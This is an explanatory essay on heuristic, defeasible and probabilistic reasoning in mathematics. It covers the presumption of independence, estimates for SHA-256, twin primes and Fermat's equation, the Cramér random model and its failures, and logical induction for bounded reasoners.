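# Heuristic and defeasible reasoning in mathematics: formal theories for reasoners who cannot wait for proof

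## What is heuristic mathematical reasoning, and why do bounded reasoners need it?

Heuristic mathematical reasoning uses arguments that fall short of proof to judge how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, or how large a quantity is. In a proof, each step follows with certainty from axioms or earlier steps. For example, an even number has the form 2k, and its square is 4k², so the square of an even number is even. A conjecture is an unproved statement that mathematicians take seriously and often believe. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742 and is still unproved, but hardly anyone doubts it. The reasons for such confidence are defeasible, which means that it is reasonable to accept them now, but a further argument could overturn them even if no earlier step was wrong. Similarly, someone who sees wet streets can reasonably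 conclude that it rained, but learning that a water main burst would undermine that conclusion without revealing a mistake in the original reasoning.

Heuristic reasoning matters most to bounded reasoners (or bounded agents), which have limited time and computation and therefore do not know all the consequences of what they know. All humans and computers are bounded reasoners. On some questions, such as some in cryptography, the limits are so tight that neither proof nor experiment helps at all.

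### An estimate for SHA-256

SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed public procedure that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits (zeros and ones). In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety), Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros. The definition of SHA-256 logically determines the answer.

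If the answer is yes, the input itself is a very short proof. But SHA-256 is meant to offer no faster way to find an input that produces a chosen output than trying inputs one by one, and there are 2²⁵⁶ of them, roughly 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a billion billion inputs every second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

Sampling doesn't help either. Sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method, means estimating an average by evaluating random cases and assuming that the unseen cases resemble them, as a pollster does by asking a thousand voters about an election. If a billion random inputs all fail to give zeros, one would expect that result whether a single input in the whole list worked or none did. Christiano and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

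The remaining option is to examine how the function works. For inputs of a fixed length, SHA-256 is a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. For example, "(z₁ AND z₂) XOR z₃" is a circuit with two gates. One can imagine choosing each input bit by a coin flip, then follow the probabilities through the network gate by gate.

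To do this, Christiano and colleagues presume that the two values entering each gate are independent, meaning that knowing one would not change the odds on the other. Almost every intermediate value is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is each of the 256 output bits. They also presume that the output bits are independent of one another, so any given input produces all zeros with probability (½)²⁵⁶, or 2⁻²⁵⁶. Finally, they presume that the outputs for different inputs are independent. If N = 2²⁵⁶ is the number of inputs, each input fails to produce all zeros with probability 1 − 1/N, so all of them fail with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which for large N is very close to 1/e, about 0.37. The probability that at least one input produces all zeros is therefore about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

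Everything in this derivation is ordinary deduction except the three presumptions of independence. SHA-256 is a fixed function and nothing about it is random, so it is odd to call its outputs for different inputs independent in the literal sense. Here the word means that the reasoner knows of no relation between them.

### The presumption of independence

The expectation of a quantity X, written E[X], is its average value with each possibility weighted by its probability. For one roll of a fair die, it is 3.5. The general rule is that when two quantities are independent, the expectation of their product equals the product of their expectations, so the product of two separate die rolls averages 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25. The equation can fail when the quantities are related. For example, the square of a single roll averages about 15.2, not 12.25.

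The presumption of independence is the default of estimating E[XY] as E[X]E[Y] until someone points out a relation between X and Y. (Probabilities are the special case in which X and Y each equal 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not.) Christiano and colleagues do not claim the rule is new, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with essentially the same one in a 2012 blog post. They argue that anyone committed to naming a number needs a default, and that without information there is no more reason to guess that X and Y rise together than that one rises as the other falls. A reader may decline to name a number, and a proof checker in effect gives none until it receives a proof, but anyone who has to decide something in the meantime does not have that option.

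The default applies widely. In another example, fifteen frictionless billiard balls start at random places on the left half of a table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Nobody can track their exact distribution, but the calculation becomes easy if one treats the balls as independent, and each ball's position as independent of its velocity. Under these assumptions, within twenty seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either side, and the chance that most of them are still on the left is 50%.

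Presuming independence can also go wrong in very small cases. Christiano and colleagues give a circuit with three input bits in which two AND gates feed a final XOR gate. Working gate by gate under this presumption, they get a probability of 3/8 for each AND gate, and (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, about 47%, for the output. The true figure is 2/8, because only two of the eight possible inputs make the output 1. The two AND gates share an input, so they tend to have the same value, and XOR gives 1 only when they differ. Anyone can catch the mistake here by listing all eight cases, but with 2²⁵⁶ cases the only protection is for someone to notice the relation.

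### How a probability of 1 can be wrong

The 63% estimate for SHA-256 leaves a 37% probability that the function happens to miss the all-zero output. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "chance", and the estimate already includes it. They distinguish it from defeasibility, the possibility that someone will find an unnoticed relation that completely changes the estimate. Suppose a cryptographer proved that SHA-256 never sends two different 256-bit inputs to the same output. There are as many 256-bit outputs as 256-bit inputs, so every output would have to occur, and the estimate would jump from 63% to 100%. The old derivation would contain no slip, but the independence it presumed would have turned out not to hold.

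Christiano and colleagues think it is easy to find arguments that shift the estimate for SHA-256 by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but they would regard an argument that shifted it by even 2⁻¹²⁸ as a major development in cryptanalysis. The 63% does not reflect how likely such a discovery is, which is a judgement about the state of cryptography.

A heuristic argument can assign probability 1 to a false statement. For example, if we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, the standard estimate for the density of primes implies, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive integers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

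That relation is easy to spot, but the one behind a³ + b³ = c³ is much harder to see. If we treat being a cube and being a sum of two cubes as independent properties of a number, the expected number of solutions in positive whole numbers grows without limit as the numbers get larger, though extremely slowly, and the estimated probability that a solution exists is 1. There should be about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but a search finds none. That alone could be bad luck, since the estimate gives an empty search a probability of about 1/e³, or 5%. But an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are therefore none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

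Christiano and colleagues add that such a dramatic revision is peculiar to this equation, and that the simple argument is usually right when it leads us to expect a few very sparse solutions. Even so, anyone betting on a heuristic estimate should lower their confidence in it, and they can't tell from the estimate itself by how much.

### Logical omniscience

A deeper difficulty with the 63% is that standard probability theory does not permit it. Under the usual axioms, logically equivalent statements must have equal probability. A theorem is true in every possible case, as "0 = 0" is, so the two are equivalent and the theorem must have probability 1. Its negation must have probability 0. A reasoner who obeyed the axioms would therefore be certain of every theorem, including those whose proofs nobody has found, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. A finite but infeasible search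 would settle the SHA-256 question, so the axioms allow only 0 or 1 as the probability of either answer.

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) considers the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. Nobody had calculated that far, and a probability of about 1/10 is natural for betting purposes, but under his own theory, "in common with most other theories", he had to reject that value. He therefore proposed weakening one axiom, so that equivalent statements must have equal probability only if *you have seen* that they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 once you have proved it. When you derive a contradiction from a set of beliefs, you judge that the set "is now unreasonable", whereas under the old theory it was unreasonable all along. Good thought the issue mattered in practice, since applied mathematicians constantly assume that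 a convergent sequence is near its limit because the last three terms are close together, and chess players make similar assumptions to save time. In later work connected with computer chess, he used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thinking alone, without new observations.

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2012) considers a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking's remedy, which resembles Good's, is to require certainty only about the logical truths that the person knows to be logical truths. This remedy also undermines a familiar defence of the strict axioms, that a clever bookmaker can sell anyone who violates them a set of bets that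 is sure to lose. If someone assigns probability 1/10 to a particular value of a digit of π, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit only by already knowing the digit.

Both repairs allow a probability of 1/10, but neither requires it. Someone who put 9/10 on the digit being a 7, and spread the rest over the other nine digits, would break none of Good's rules until the digit was calculated. The weakened axioms determine when a bounded reasoner must change a probability, but not how to choose it in the first place. One proposal for choosing it is the presumption of independence. Another is to have the reasoner learn such probabilities from experience with earlier statements.

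Work on "heuristics" in the psychologists' sense, reasoning shortcuts that ignore some of the evidence, suggests that a limited reasoner should not always try to come as close as it can to the ideal rules. In *Reasoning with heuristics*, Karlan (2021) points out that people cannot apply ideal rules perfectly, and that shortcuts often give more accurate conclusions than ideal rules applied badly. One shortcut, Take the Best, decides between two options on the first good reason that separates them. In studies that Karlan cites, it beat six rival methods at predicting facts about cities and did better at medical diagnosis than rules that use more information. These tasks are very different from number theory, and a heuristic argument in mathematics is more than a shortcut, since it is a derivation with defaults in it. But it too should be compared with what a limited reasoner could otherwise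 manage, rather than with ideal rules applied perfectly. Karlan also concedes that shortcuts lose their accuracy outside the environments that suit them, and the three-bit circuit shows that the presumption of independence has the same weakness.

### Truths that may have no proof

So far, the problem has been that proofs can take too much computation to find. A proof about SHA-256 exists, since one could in principle try every input, but other statements may have no proof at all. In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, Conway (2013) argues that some quite simple truths are "unsettleable", meaning that they can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms of set theory.

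It is a theorem that if the chosen axioms are consistent and strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved from them. Conway gives an example using a game played with a whole number and a fixed list of fractions. At each step, the player multiplies the number by the first fraction on the list that yields another whole number, stopping if the result is 1. Games of this kind can imitate any computer program. Conway gives a list of 24 fractions that, from a suitable starting number, imitates a program searching for a proof of "0 = 1" from the axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the game never ends. But they cannot prove that it never ends, because that would prove their own consistency, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 rules out.

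Such a game is contrived, and Conway wanted a natural example. He chose a rule for shuffling the whole numbers: 2k goes to 3k, 4k + 1 goes to 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 goes to 3k − 1. Starting from 8, the sequence runs 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51, 38 and so on, and the question is whether it ever returns to 8. An even number grows by a factor of 3/2, and an odd one shrinks to about 3/4 of its size. If evens and odds turn up like independent coin flips, the numbers roughly double every twelve steps. Conway followed the sequence forwards and backwards past 10⁴⁰⁰, and in a longer run past 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, and he writes that nobody can seriously believe it will come back. He calls such facts "probvious", short for probabilistically obvious. But there is still a tiny positive probability that the forward and backward paths meet at some enormous number, and he sees no reason that a proof could use to rule this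 out.

He admits that one of his own examples casts some doubt on the probabilistic argument. On the path that starts from 82, the numbers fall by a factor of more than 75,989 over 227 steps in which they should have grown by a factor of almost 2¹⁹. That requires about 149 odd numbers in 227 steps. In 227 tosses of a fair coin, at least that many heads would come up about twice in a million tries, but the paths he plotted contain tens of thousands of overlapping stretches in which such a run could occur.

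Unsettleable games have been proved to exist, but the claim that this particular sequence is unsettleable is another defeasible heuristic judgement. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ also looked like a matter of luck until someone found the identity. Within the same paper, Conway changed his mind about a related case, the Collatz problem, which asks whether one always reaches 1 by halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1. In the main text he gives it a slight chance of being unsettleable, and in a postscript he finds it very likely. Aaronson is more reserved in *Incompleteness ex machina*, noting that 88 years after Gödel it was still unknown whether any major open problem outside transfinite set theory, such as the Riemann hypothesis, is beyond proof in this sense.

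Conway reassures readers who want a proof that published proofs are fallacious far more often than the tiny probability of error he gives for his own argument. That probability covers only chance, so the comparison makes his argument look more reliable than it is. It would be fairer to compare how often published proofs are fallacious with how often arguments of this type are overturned.

Bounded agents and auditors of AI systems both need an answer to that question. A bounded agent has to act before it has a proof, as Hacking's gambler does with the uncomputed digit. An auditor has to judge whether an AI system will ever do something disastrous on inputs too rare for tests to find. This problem has much the same form as the question about SHA-256.

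## How do mathematicians estimate whether an unproved conjecture is true?

Number theory is a good place to test estimates like the 63% for SHA-256. Mathematicians have made such estimates about primes and equations for roughly a century, and proofs and computer searches have since settled enough of the questions to show where the method works and where it doesn't. The usual first example is the twin prime conjecture, which is still open. It states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

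### Counting twin primes

The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, implies that about 1 in ln N whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, this is about one in fourteen. Nobody can calculate directly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, so mathematicians presume that the two events are independent and multiply their probabilities: 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln² N. This gives an estimate of N/ln² N such pairs up to N, or 5,239 for N = 10⁶.

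The two events are clearly related, though. Any prime above 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2, which makes x + 2 twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. Divisibility by other small primes also relates the two events. The correction factor for each prime is the true chance that it divides neither x nor x + 2, divided by the chance that independence would give. For 2, these chances are 1/2 and 1/4, so the factor is 2. For 3, x must leave remainder 2, so the true chance is 1/3, independence would give (2/3)² = 4/9, and the factor is 3/4. For every larger prime p, x must avoid two remainders, so the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)². This is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it gets closer to 1 as p grows.

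The running product of these factors is 2, 1.5, 1.41, 1.37 and so on, and approaches about 1.32. Mathematicians write the limit as 2C₂, where C₂ = 0.660… is the twin prime constant, the product of the factors for all odd primes. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that this correction is enough in the long run, so that the ratio of 2C₂N/ln² N to the true count tends to 1 as N grows.

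For N = 1,000,000, the corrected estimate is 6,917, and the true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining error comes from using the density at N for all the numbers below it. Since ln² is about 48 near 1,000 and about 191 near a million, twin primes are about four times as common near 1,000. Ekedahl (2005), in *Prime number heuristics*, writes the expected number of primes up to x as a sum of 1/ln n over every n, which gives each number its own density. Doing the same for twin primes means replacing N/ln² N with the integral of 1/ln² t from 2 to N.

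| Estimate of twin prime pairs up to 10⁶ | Value |
|---|---|
| N/ln² N | 5,239 |
| 2C₂N/ln² N | 6,917 |
| 2C₂ × the integral of 1/ln² t | 8,248 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The ratio of the two corrected formulas approaches 1, but slowly. The integral is 19% larger at a million and still about 1% larger at 10¹⁰⁰. Its error at a million is 79 pairs. If twin primes occurred at random at this rate, a typical error would be about √8,248, or 91. Chance has a much bigger relative effect over short ranges. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the corrected formula gives about 1.6 pairs, but there are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A random count with that average would be at least four about 7% of the time.

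The estimate grows without limit as N grows. If one also assumes that outcomes at different values of x are independent, the chance that the pairs ever stop is 0, so the estimated probability that the twin prime conjecture is true is 1.

The correction for small primes also fixes the mistake about consecutive primes from the previous section. Without it, the estimate for x and x + 1 is the same 5,239 pairs up to a million. That estimate presumes a 1/4 chance that 2 divides neither x nor x + 1, but the actual chance is 0 because one of them is always even. The correction factor for 2 is therefore 0, which makes the whole estimate 0.

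In his 2012 blog post, Terence Tao names each of these steps. His "basic" heuristic is the presumption of independence, which applies to events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated. His "advanced" heuristic applies to events with an obvious correlation and no sign of any other. It expects them to be independent after accounting for the source of that correlation, which for twin primes is the remainders of x on division by small primes. The basic heuristic is often enough to tell whether there are finitely or infinitely many examples, because a correction factor of 1.32 doesn't change the answer. A factor of 0 does change it, and one can only rule that out by working out the correction.

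### What has been proved about twin primes

The estimate takes half a page, but a century later nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many of the pairs. Mathematicians have proved results about longer patterns. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) defines an admissible pattern as a list of shifts that, for every prime p, misses at least one remainder modulo p. The shifts 0 and 2 pass this test, while 0 and 1 fail because they cover both remainders modulo 2. The general form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture states that for every admissible pattern, there are infinitely many n for which all the shifted numbers are prime. The proved results are much weaker, showing that if an admissible pattern is long enough, at least two of the shifted numbers are prime for infinitely many n.

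That is enough to bound the gap between consecutive primes. The shortest admissible pattern of 50 numbers spans 246, so a theorem about such patterns shows that gaps of at most 246 occur infinitely often. This bound was the record from 2014 until August 2026, when Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) reduced the pattern to 49 numbers and the bound to 240. According to Chip's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), researchers at the company Axiom Math built on her ideas to reach 212 within three days, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then reached 186. Lewulis, writing in October, credits Stadlmann with 240 and describes the improvements in several later preprints as claims.

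The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, remains unproved as of late 2026. Even assuming a strong further conjecture about how evenly primes spread out, the methods behind the 2014 record show only that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 6. The obstacle is the parity barrier, a limit on sieve methods, which find primes by removing multiples of smaller primes. To pick out only primes, even for a pattern of two numbers, these methods would need information about primes that Lewulis calls well beyond reach. Unlike the estimate, which only has to include the relations that someone has noticed, a proof has to rule out every relation that could make the count wrong.

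### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the proof in 1995, so we can check heuristic estimates of whether the theorem is true against the known answer. Christiano and colleagues work through a standard heuristic argument for the theorem, which also appears in a 1971 paper by Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam.

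For a fixed a and any whole number b from 1 to a, aⁿ + bⁿ is greater than aⁿ and at most 2aⁿ. This range contains aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about ra of them are nth powers, where r = ⁿ√2 − 1 (0.41 for n = 2, 0.26 for n = 3 and 0.19 for n = 4). If being an nth power is independent of having the form aⁿ + bⁿ, the expected number that are both is a × ra/aⁿ, or r/aⁿ⁻².

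The expected number of solutions is the sum of these terms over all a. For n = 2 every a contributes 0.41, so there should be infinitely many solutions, as there are, starting with 3² + 4² = 5². For n = 3 the terms are 0.26/a, and their sum also grows without limit, though only logarithmically. For n = 4 the terms shrink like 1/a² and have a finite sum. A more careful estimate, which rounds the number of fourth powers in each range down to a whole number, gives a 2.8% probability that any solution exists. The probability is 0.14% for n = 5 and 0.005% for all higher powers together.

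These are statements about the reasoner's uncertainty. The argument multiplies two proportions to get the share of numbers in the range that have both forms. The result is positive but below 1/aⁿ, so it cannot be the true share, which is 0 if no number qualifies and at least 1/aⁿ otherwise.

Christiano and colleagues then revise the 2.8% for n = 4 four times:

- **2.8% to 2.3%, from checking a case.** The smallest a that contributes anything is 6, and it accounts for about half a percentage point. The only fourth power in its range is 7⁴ = 2,401. Subtracting 6⁴ leaves 1,105, which lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296, so there is no solution with a = 6.
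- **2.3% to 1.4%, from scaling.** Multiplying a solution through by any whole number gives another solution. If there was none for smaller values of a, a new one must therefore have a and b without a common factor. This holds for about 61% of pairs.
- **1.4% to 1.7%, from bunching.** Fourth powers and sums of the form a⁴ + b⁴ are both more common near the bottom of the range, so they coincide about 18% more often than an even spread would suggest.
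- **1.7% to 2.2%, from remainders.** Every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5. This crowds both types of number into a few of the five possible remainders, which raises the estimate by a third. Other divisors call for similar adjustments, some upwards and some downwards.

The theoretical corrections are modest and partly cancel, so someone who had stopped at 2.8% would not have been badly misled. Searching for solutions is much more effective, because nearly all the probability sits at small values of a. After a modest number of checks, Christiano and colleagues put the chance of no solution for any n above 3 at 99.99%. Fermat proved that there are no solutions for n = 4 by showing that any solution would lead to a smaller one. None of the four revisions uses that relation, but the estimate still favored the correct answer.

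### Why cubes failed and Euler's fourth powers did not

As the previous section described, a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions despite the estimate, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one and there are no small ones. The estimate wrongly presumes that solutions for different values of a are independent.

An equation such as a³ + b³ = c³ describes an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rule for combining known solutions into new ones. Its solutions therefore come in families, and the solutions in a family either all exist or all don't. The equation a³ + b³ = 9c³ looks almost the same and gets nearly the same estimate, but 1³ + 2³ = 9 × 1³ is a solution, and the combining rule then gives infinitely many more. Estimates for many equations of this type can be right on average even when each one is badly wrong.

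In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. A heuristic count suggests that it has infinitely many, but that they are very sparse. The number of triples (a, b, c) with entries up to N grows like N³, and a number near N⁴ is a fourth power with probability about 1/N³. Each doubling of N therefore adds the same small amount to the expected number of solutions. With the constants included, and ignoring restrictions on remainders, the expected number with d up to half a million is about 1.3.

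Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest solution, 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Its size is about what the rough count would lead us to expect. An unsuccessful search up to 10,000 would have been weak evidence for the conjecture because, by the same count, such a search had about a 40% chance of finding nothing.

The expected number of solutions grows like a logarithm in both problems, and a moderate search finds none in either. Nobody could have told from this evidence alone that the equation for cubes has no solutions and Euler's equation has infinitely many. The cubes differ because someone found a rule that reduces every large solution to a smaller one, and nobody has found such a rule for Euler's equation. Christiano and colleagues treat the cubes as the exception, and they are probably right, but two examples can't show how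 rare such exceptions are.

### The Cramér random model

Mathematicians can study a random model of the primes instead of building a new estimate for every question about them. Harald Cramér proposed such a model in 1936. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019) give a version in which each whole number n from 3 upwards enters a random set with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Whatever is true of this set with probability 1 becomes a conjecture about the actual primes.

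In the random model, the expected number of primes up to x is close to li(x), the integral of 1/ln t, and with probability 1 the actual number differs from li(x) by no more than about √x. The same claim about the real primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the AI system Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it a day after he published it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the proof as formally verified but expects that it will be arduous for humans to understand, and the institute has not yet awarded its prize. Formal checking does seem to matter.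 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the three since withdrawn all came from the group without machine-checked proofs. If Alpöge's proof stands, the random model's prediction about the real primes was correct.

The model also gives a figure for the longest gaps between primes, about ln² n. *Probabilistic models for primes and large gaps* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) derives it in a few lines. The chance that none of the k numbers after n enters the random set is (1 − 1/ln n)ᵏ, or about e raised to the power −k/ln n. If k = c ln² n, this equals 1/nᶜ. The sum of these chances over all n is finite if c is greater than 1 and infinite if c is less than 1. With probability 1, then, the random set has only finitely many gaps longer than c ln² n in the first case and infinitely many in the second. Cramér wrote only that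 "some similar relation may hold" for the real primes. Below a million the longest gap is 114, and ln² of a million is 191, which is compatible with the claim but very weak evidence for it.

Theorems are very far from deciding Cramér's conjecture. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Cramér showed in 1920 that gaps near x are at most of the order of √x ln x. For x = 10²⁰ that is about 460 billion, while Cramér's model gives about 2,100. *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (Freiberg, 2026) describes two advances this year in lower bounds for the largest gaps, one due to GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI attributes to GPT-6 Astra. The stronger result shows that some gaps exceed the average gap, ln x, by a factor that grows a little more slowly than the square of ln ln x, but Cramér's conjecture requires a factor of ln x.

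### Where the model breaks down

The plain model treats x + 1 and x + 2 alike, so it wrongly implies that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. Nobody uses it for that question, and the Hardy–Littlewood factors correct it for patterns like twin primes. According to *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* (Pintz, 2007), mathematicians generally believed for about 50 years that the model was reliable for "proper problems". In 1985 Helmut Maier showed that it is wrong about the number of primes in short intervals, which had looked like a proper problem.

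An interval of length ln³ x starting at x should contain about ln² x primes. In the model, the chance that the count is off by at least, say, 1% shrinks faster than any power of 1/x, so with probability 1 only finitely many intervals miss by that much. The same argument works for any length lnᵏ x with k above 2. Maier proved that, for every such k, the actual prime counts differ from the expected figure by at least some fixed percentage infinitely often, with too many primes in some intervals and too few in others.

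Small primes are again the cause, although less obviously than for x and x + 1. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and Christiano and colleagues use this to derive the density 1/ln x heuristically. They treat divisibility by each smaller prime p as an independent event with probability 1/p, multiply the factors (1 − 1/p), and solve for the density of primes that equals the resulting product. This gives the correct density, even though the product over the actual primes up to x is about 0.56/ln x by a theorem of Franz Mertens, or 56% of the true density. The two differ because divisibility by different primes is not fully independent. For instance, no number below x is a multiple of two different primes that both exceed √x.

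Maier's intervals turn this into a contradiction. Let P be the product of all primes up to some large z, and consider the numbers just after a multiple of P. Apart from trivial cases, kP + j can be prime only if j has no prime factor up to z. If divisibility by different primes were independent, about 0.56/ln z of the possible values of j would meet this condition. But if j runs only up to z², any j that meets it is either 1 or a prime, and the prime number theorem puts the share at 0.50/ln z, which is 11% fewer candidates. Since primes spread evenly over the candidates when averaged over many multiples of P, these intervals also contain 11% fewer primes on average. For longer intervals the mismatch is smaller and can go in either direction, but it does not vanish when the interval length is any fixed power of ln x.

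Maier's result also casts doubt on the conjectured size of the longest gaps between primes. Andrew Granville argued in 1995 that if the model accounts for divisibility by small primes, gaps near n should reach at least 1.12 ln² n infinitely often. The constant in the conjecture therefore depends on which version of the model one trusts, and computation is unlikely to settle that soon.

Pintz points out another contradiction, in how much the count of primes fluctuates. In the model, the typical difference between the number of members up to x and li(x) is about √(x/ln x), or 190,000 when x = 10¹². On the Riemann hypothesis, this difference for the real primes is typically at most of the order of √x/ln x, or 36,000. The real primes are more regular than independent coin flips would be, and Pintz shows that essentially every model built from independent random choices has this problem, whatever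 probabilities it uses. Independent choices would also not produce Chebyshev's bias, a slight surplus of primes that leave remainder 3 on division by 4.

Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, compares computed counts with the model after the Hardy–Littlewood corrections and finds that the model fits twin primes better than primes. Brent traces the difference to the zeros of the zeta function, which control the fluctuations of the primes and are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. A model that is wrong about an object can therefore be more accurate about rare patterns within it.

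### Deciding when to trust a model

Tao concedes that what counts as an "obvious reason" for a correlation is subjective. Mathematicians can use his advanced heuristic to account for correlations they have noticed, but it includes no procedure for finding correlations or checking that the list is complete. Even for remainders, the best-understood source of correlations, it does not specify how many small primes to include. For twin primes, correcting only for 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives an error of a few percent, but in Maier's intervals the discrepancy comes from the combined effect of all the primes up to roughly ln x.

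In practice, mathematicians rely on experience with similar problems. They know that estimates are risky for equations with a rule for generating solutions and for questions about very short intervals. Much of this knowledge came from earlier failures, so the method looks safer in hindsight than it was when people first applied it.

From a random sample, Christiano and colleagues estimate that they could find a probabilistic argument they consider convincing for more than 75% of the 105 unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia listed. The Cramér model alone covers about 30%, and the type of count used for Fermat's equation covers about 6%. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because without a formal definition of a heuristic argument they cannot control for their own bias or measure how easily one can argue for a false conclusion. The survey also covers only unsolved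 problems, so it cannot show how often such arguments are right. A better test would give mathematicians problems whose answers were known to someone else but not to them.

The history of the Cramér model shows how long experts can overlook a relation. Nobody found the model's failure on short intervals for half a century, even though the necessary mathematics already existed. Pintz gives a simpler proof of Maier's theorem that uses only tools available in the mid-1930s, when Cramér proposed the model.

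## Can a bounded agent learn probabilities for statements it has not proved?

In number theory, someone making an estimate starts by choosing a model for one question and comparing it with what they know about similar questions. A bounded agent might prefer a single procedure that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, from "87,653 is prime" to the twin prime conjecture, and revises these probabilities as it computes more and learns which statements are true.

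Such a procedure deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but the reasoner has not worked out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate it with a computer that has an output wire. Someone may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, in which case they need to find out how the coin landed. Or they may know that the computer outputs the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, and be unsure only because they haven't calculated it. Their probability is then dynamic in Good's sense, since thinking alone can change it.

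### What the probabilities should satisfy

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman gave the standard conditions for coherence, where P(φ) is the probability of a sentence φ. Every provable sentence has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and if φ and ψ provably exclude each other, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). Probabilities that meet these conditions amount to a distribution over all the consistent ways of deciding every sentence in the language. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute can have a probability between 0 and 1.

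A bounded reasoner can't meet these conditions at any finite time, because that would take logical omniscience, but it can approach them as it runs. That alone is not very useful. A program could give every sentence probability 0, search through all proofs in order, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Its probabilities would be right in the limit for every provable or refutable sentence, but at any finite time they would only show which sentences it had already proved.

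The reasoner's probabilities should also be approximately coherent before it has a proof. Suppose a slow program outputs a single number. The statements "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" cannot both be true, so a reasoner who has noticed this should, long before the program finishes, give them probabilities that add up to at most 1. When the reasoner has no better information, its probability for a statement should match the observed rate at which similar statements are true, which gives about 10% for "the nth digit of π is a 7".

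Another natural condition is that if a general claim such as Goldbach's conjecture is true, its probability should approach 1 as the reasoner checks more cases. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable procedure can approach beliefs that satisfy this condition and even a weak form of coherence while also avoiding extreme probabilities for statements without a proof or disproof.

### Early proposals

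Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, considers a limited stock of sentences and requires the reasoner's probabilities to be coherent only with respect to deductions that stay inside it. If a proof needs a lemma from outside the stock, the reasoner doesn't have to know the conclusion. A larger stock allows more deductions, and these may force the reasoner to change some probabilities.

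The probabilistic primality tests that computer scientists developed in the 1970s, which Gaifman cites, show how useful such probabilities can be. Each round of Michael Rabin's test passes every prime but passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. A random number with about 300 digits has roughly a 1 in 690 chance of being prime. If it passes 20 rounds, the odds that it is prime rise to more than a billion to one. But this calculation needs the starting figure of 1 in 690. Coherence within a stock of sentences and Good's rules both allow that figure, but neither supplies it.

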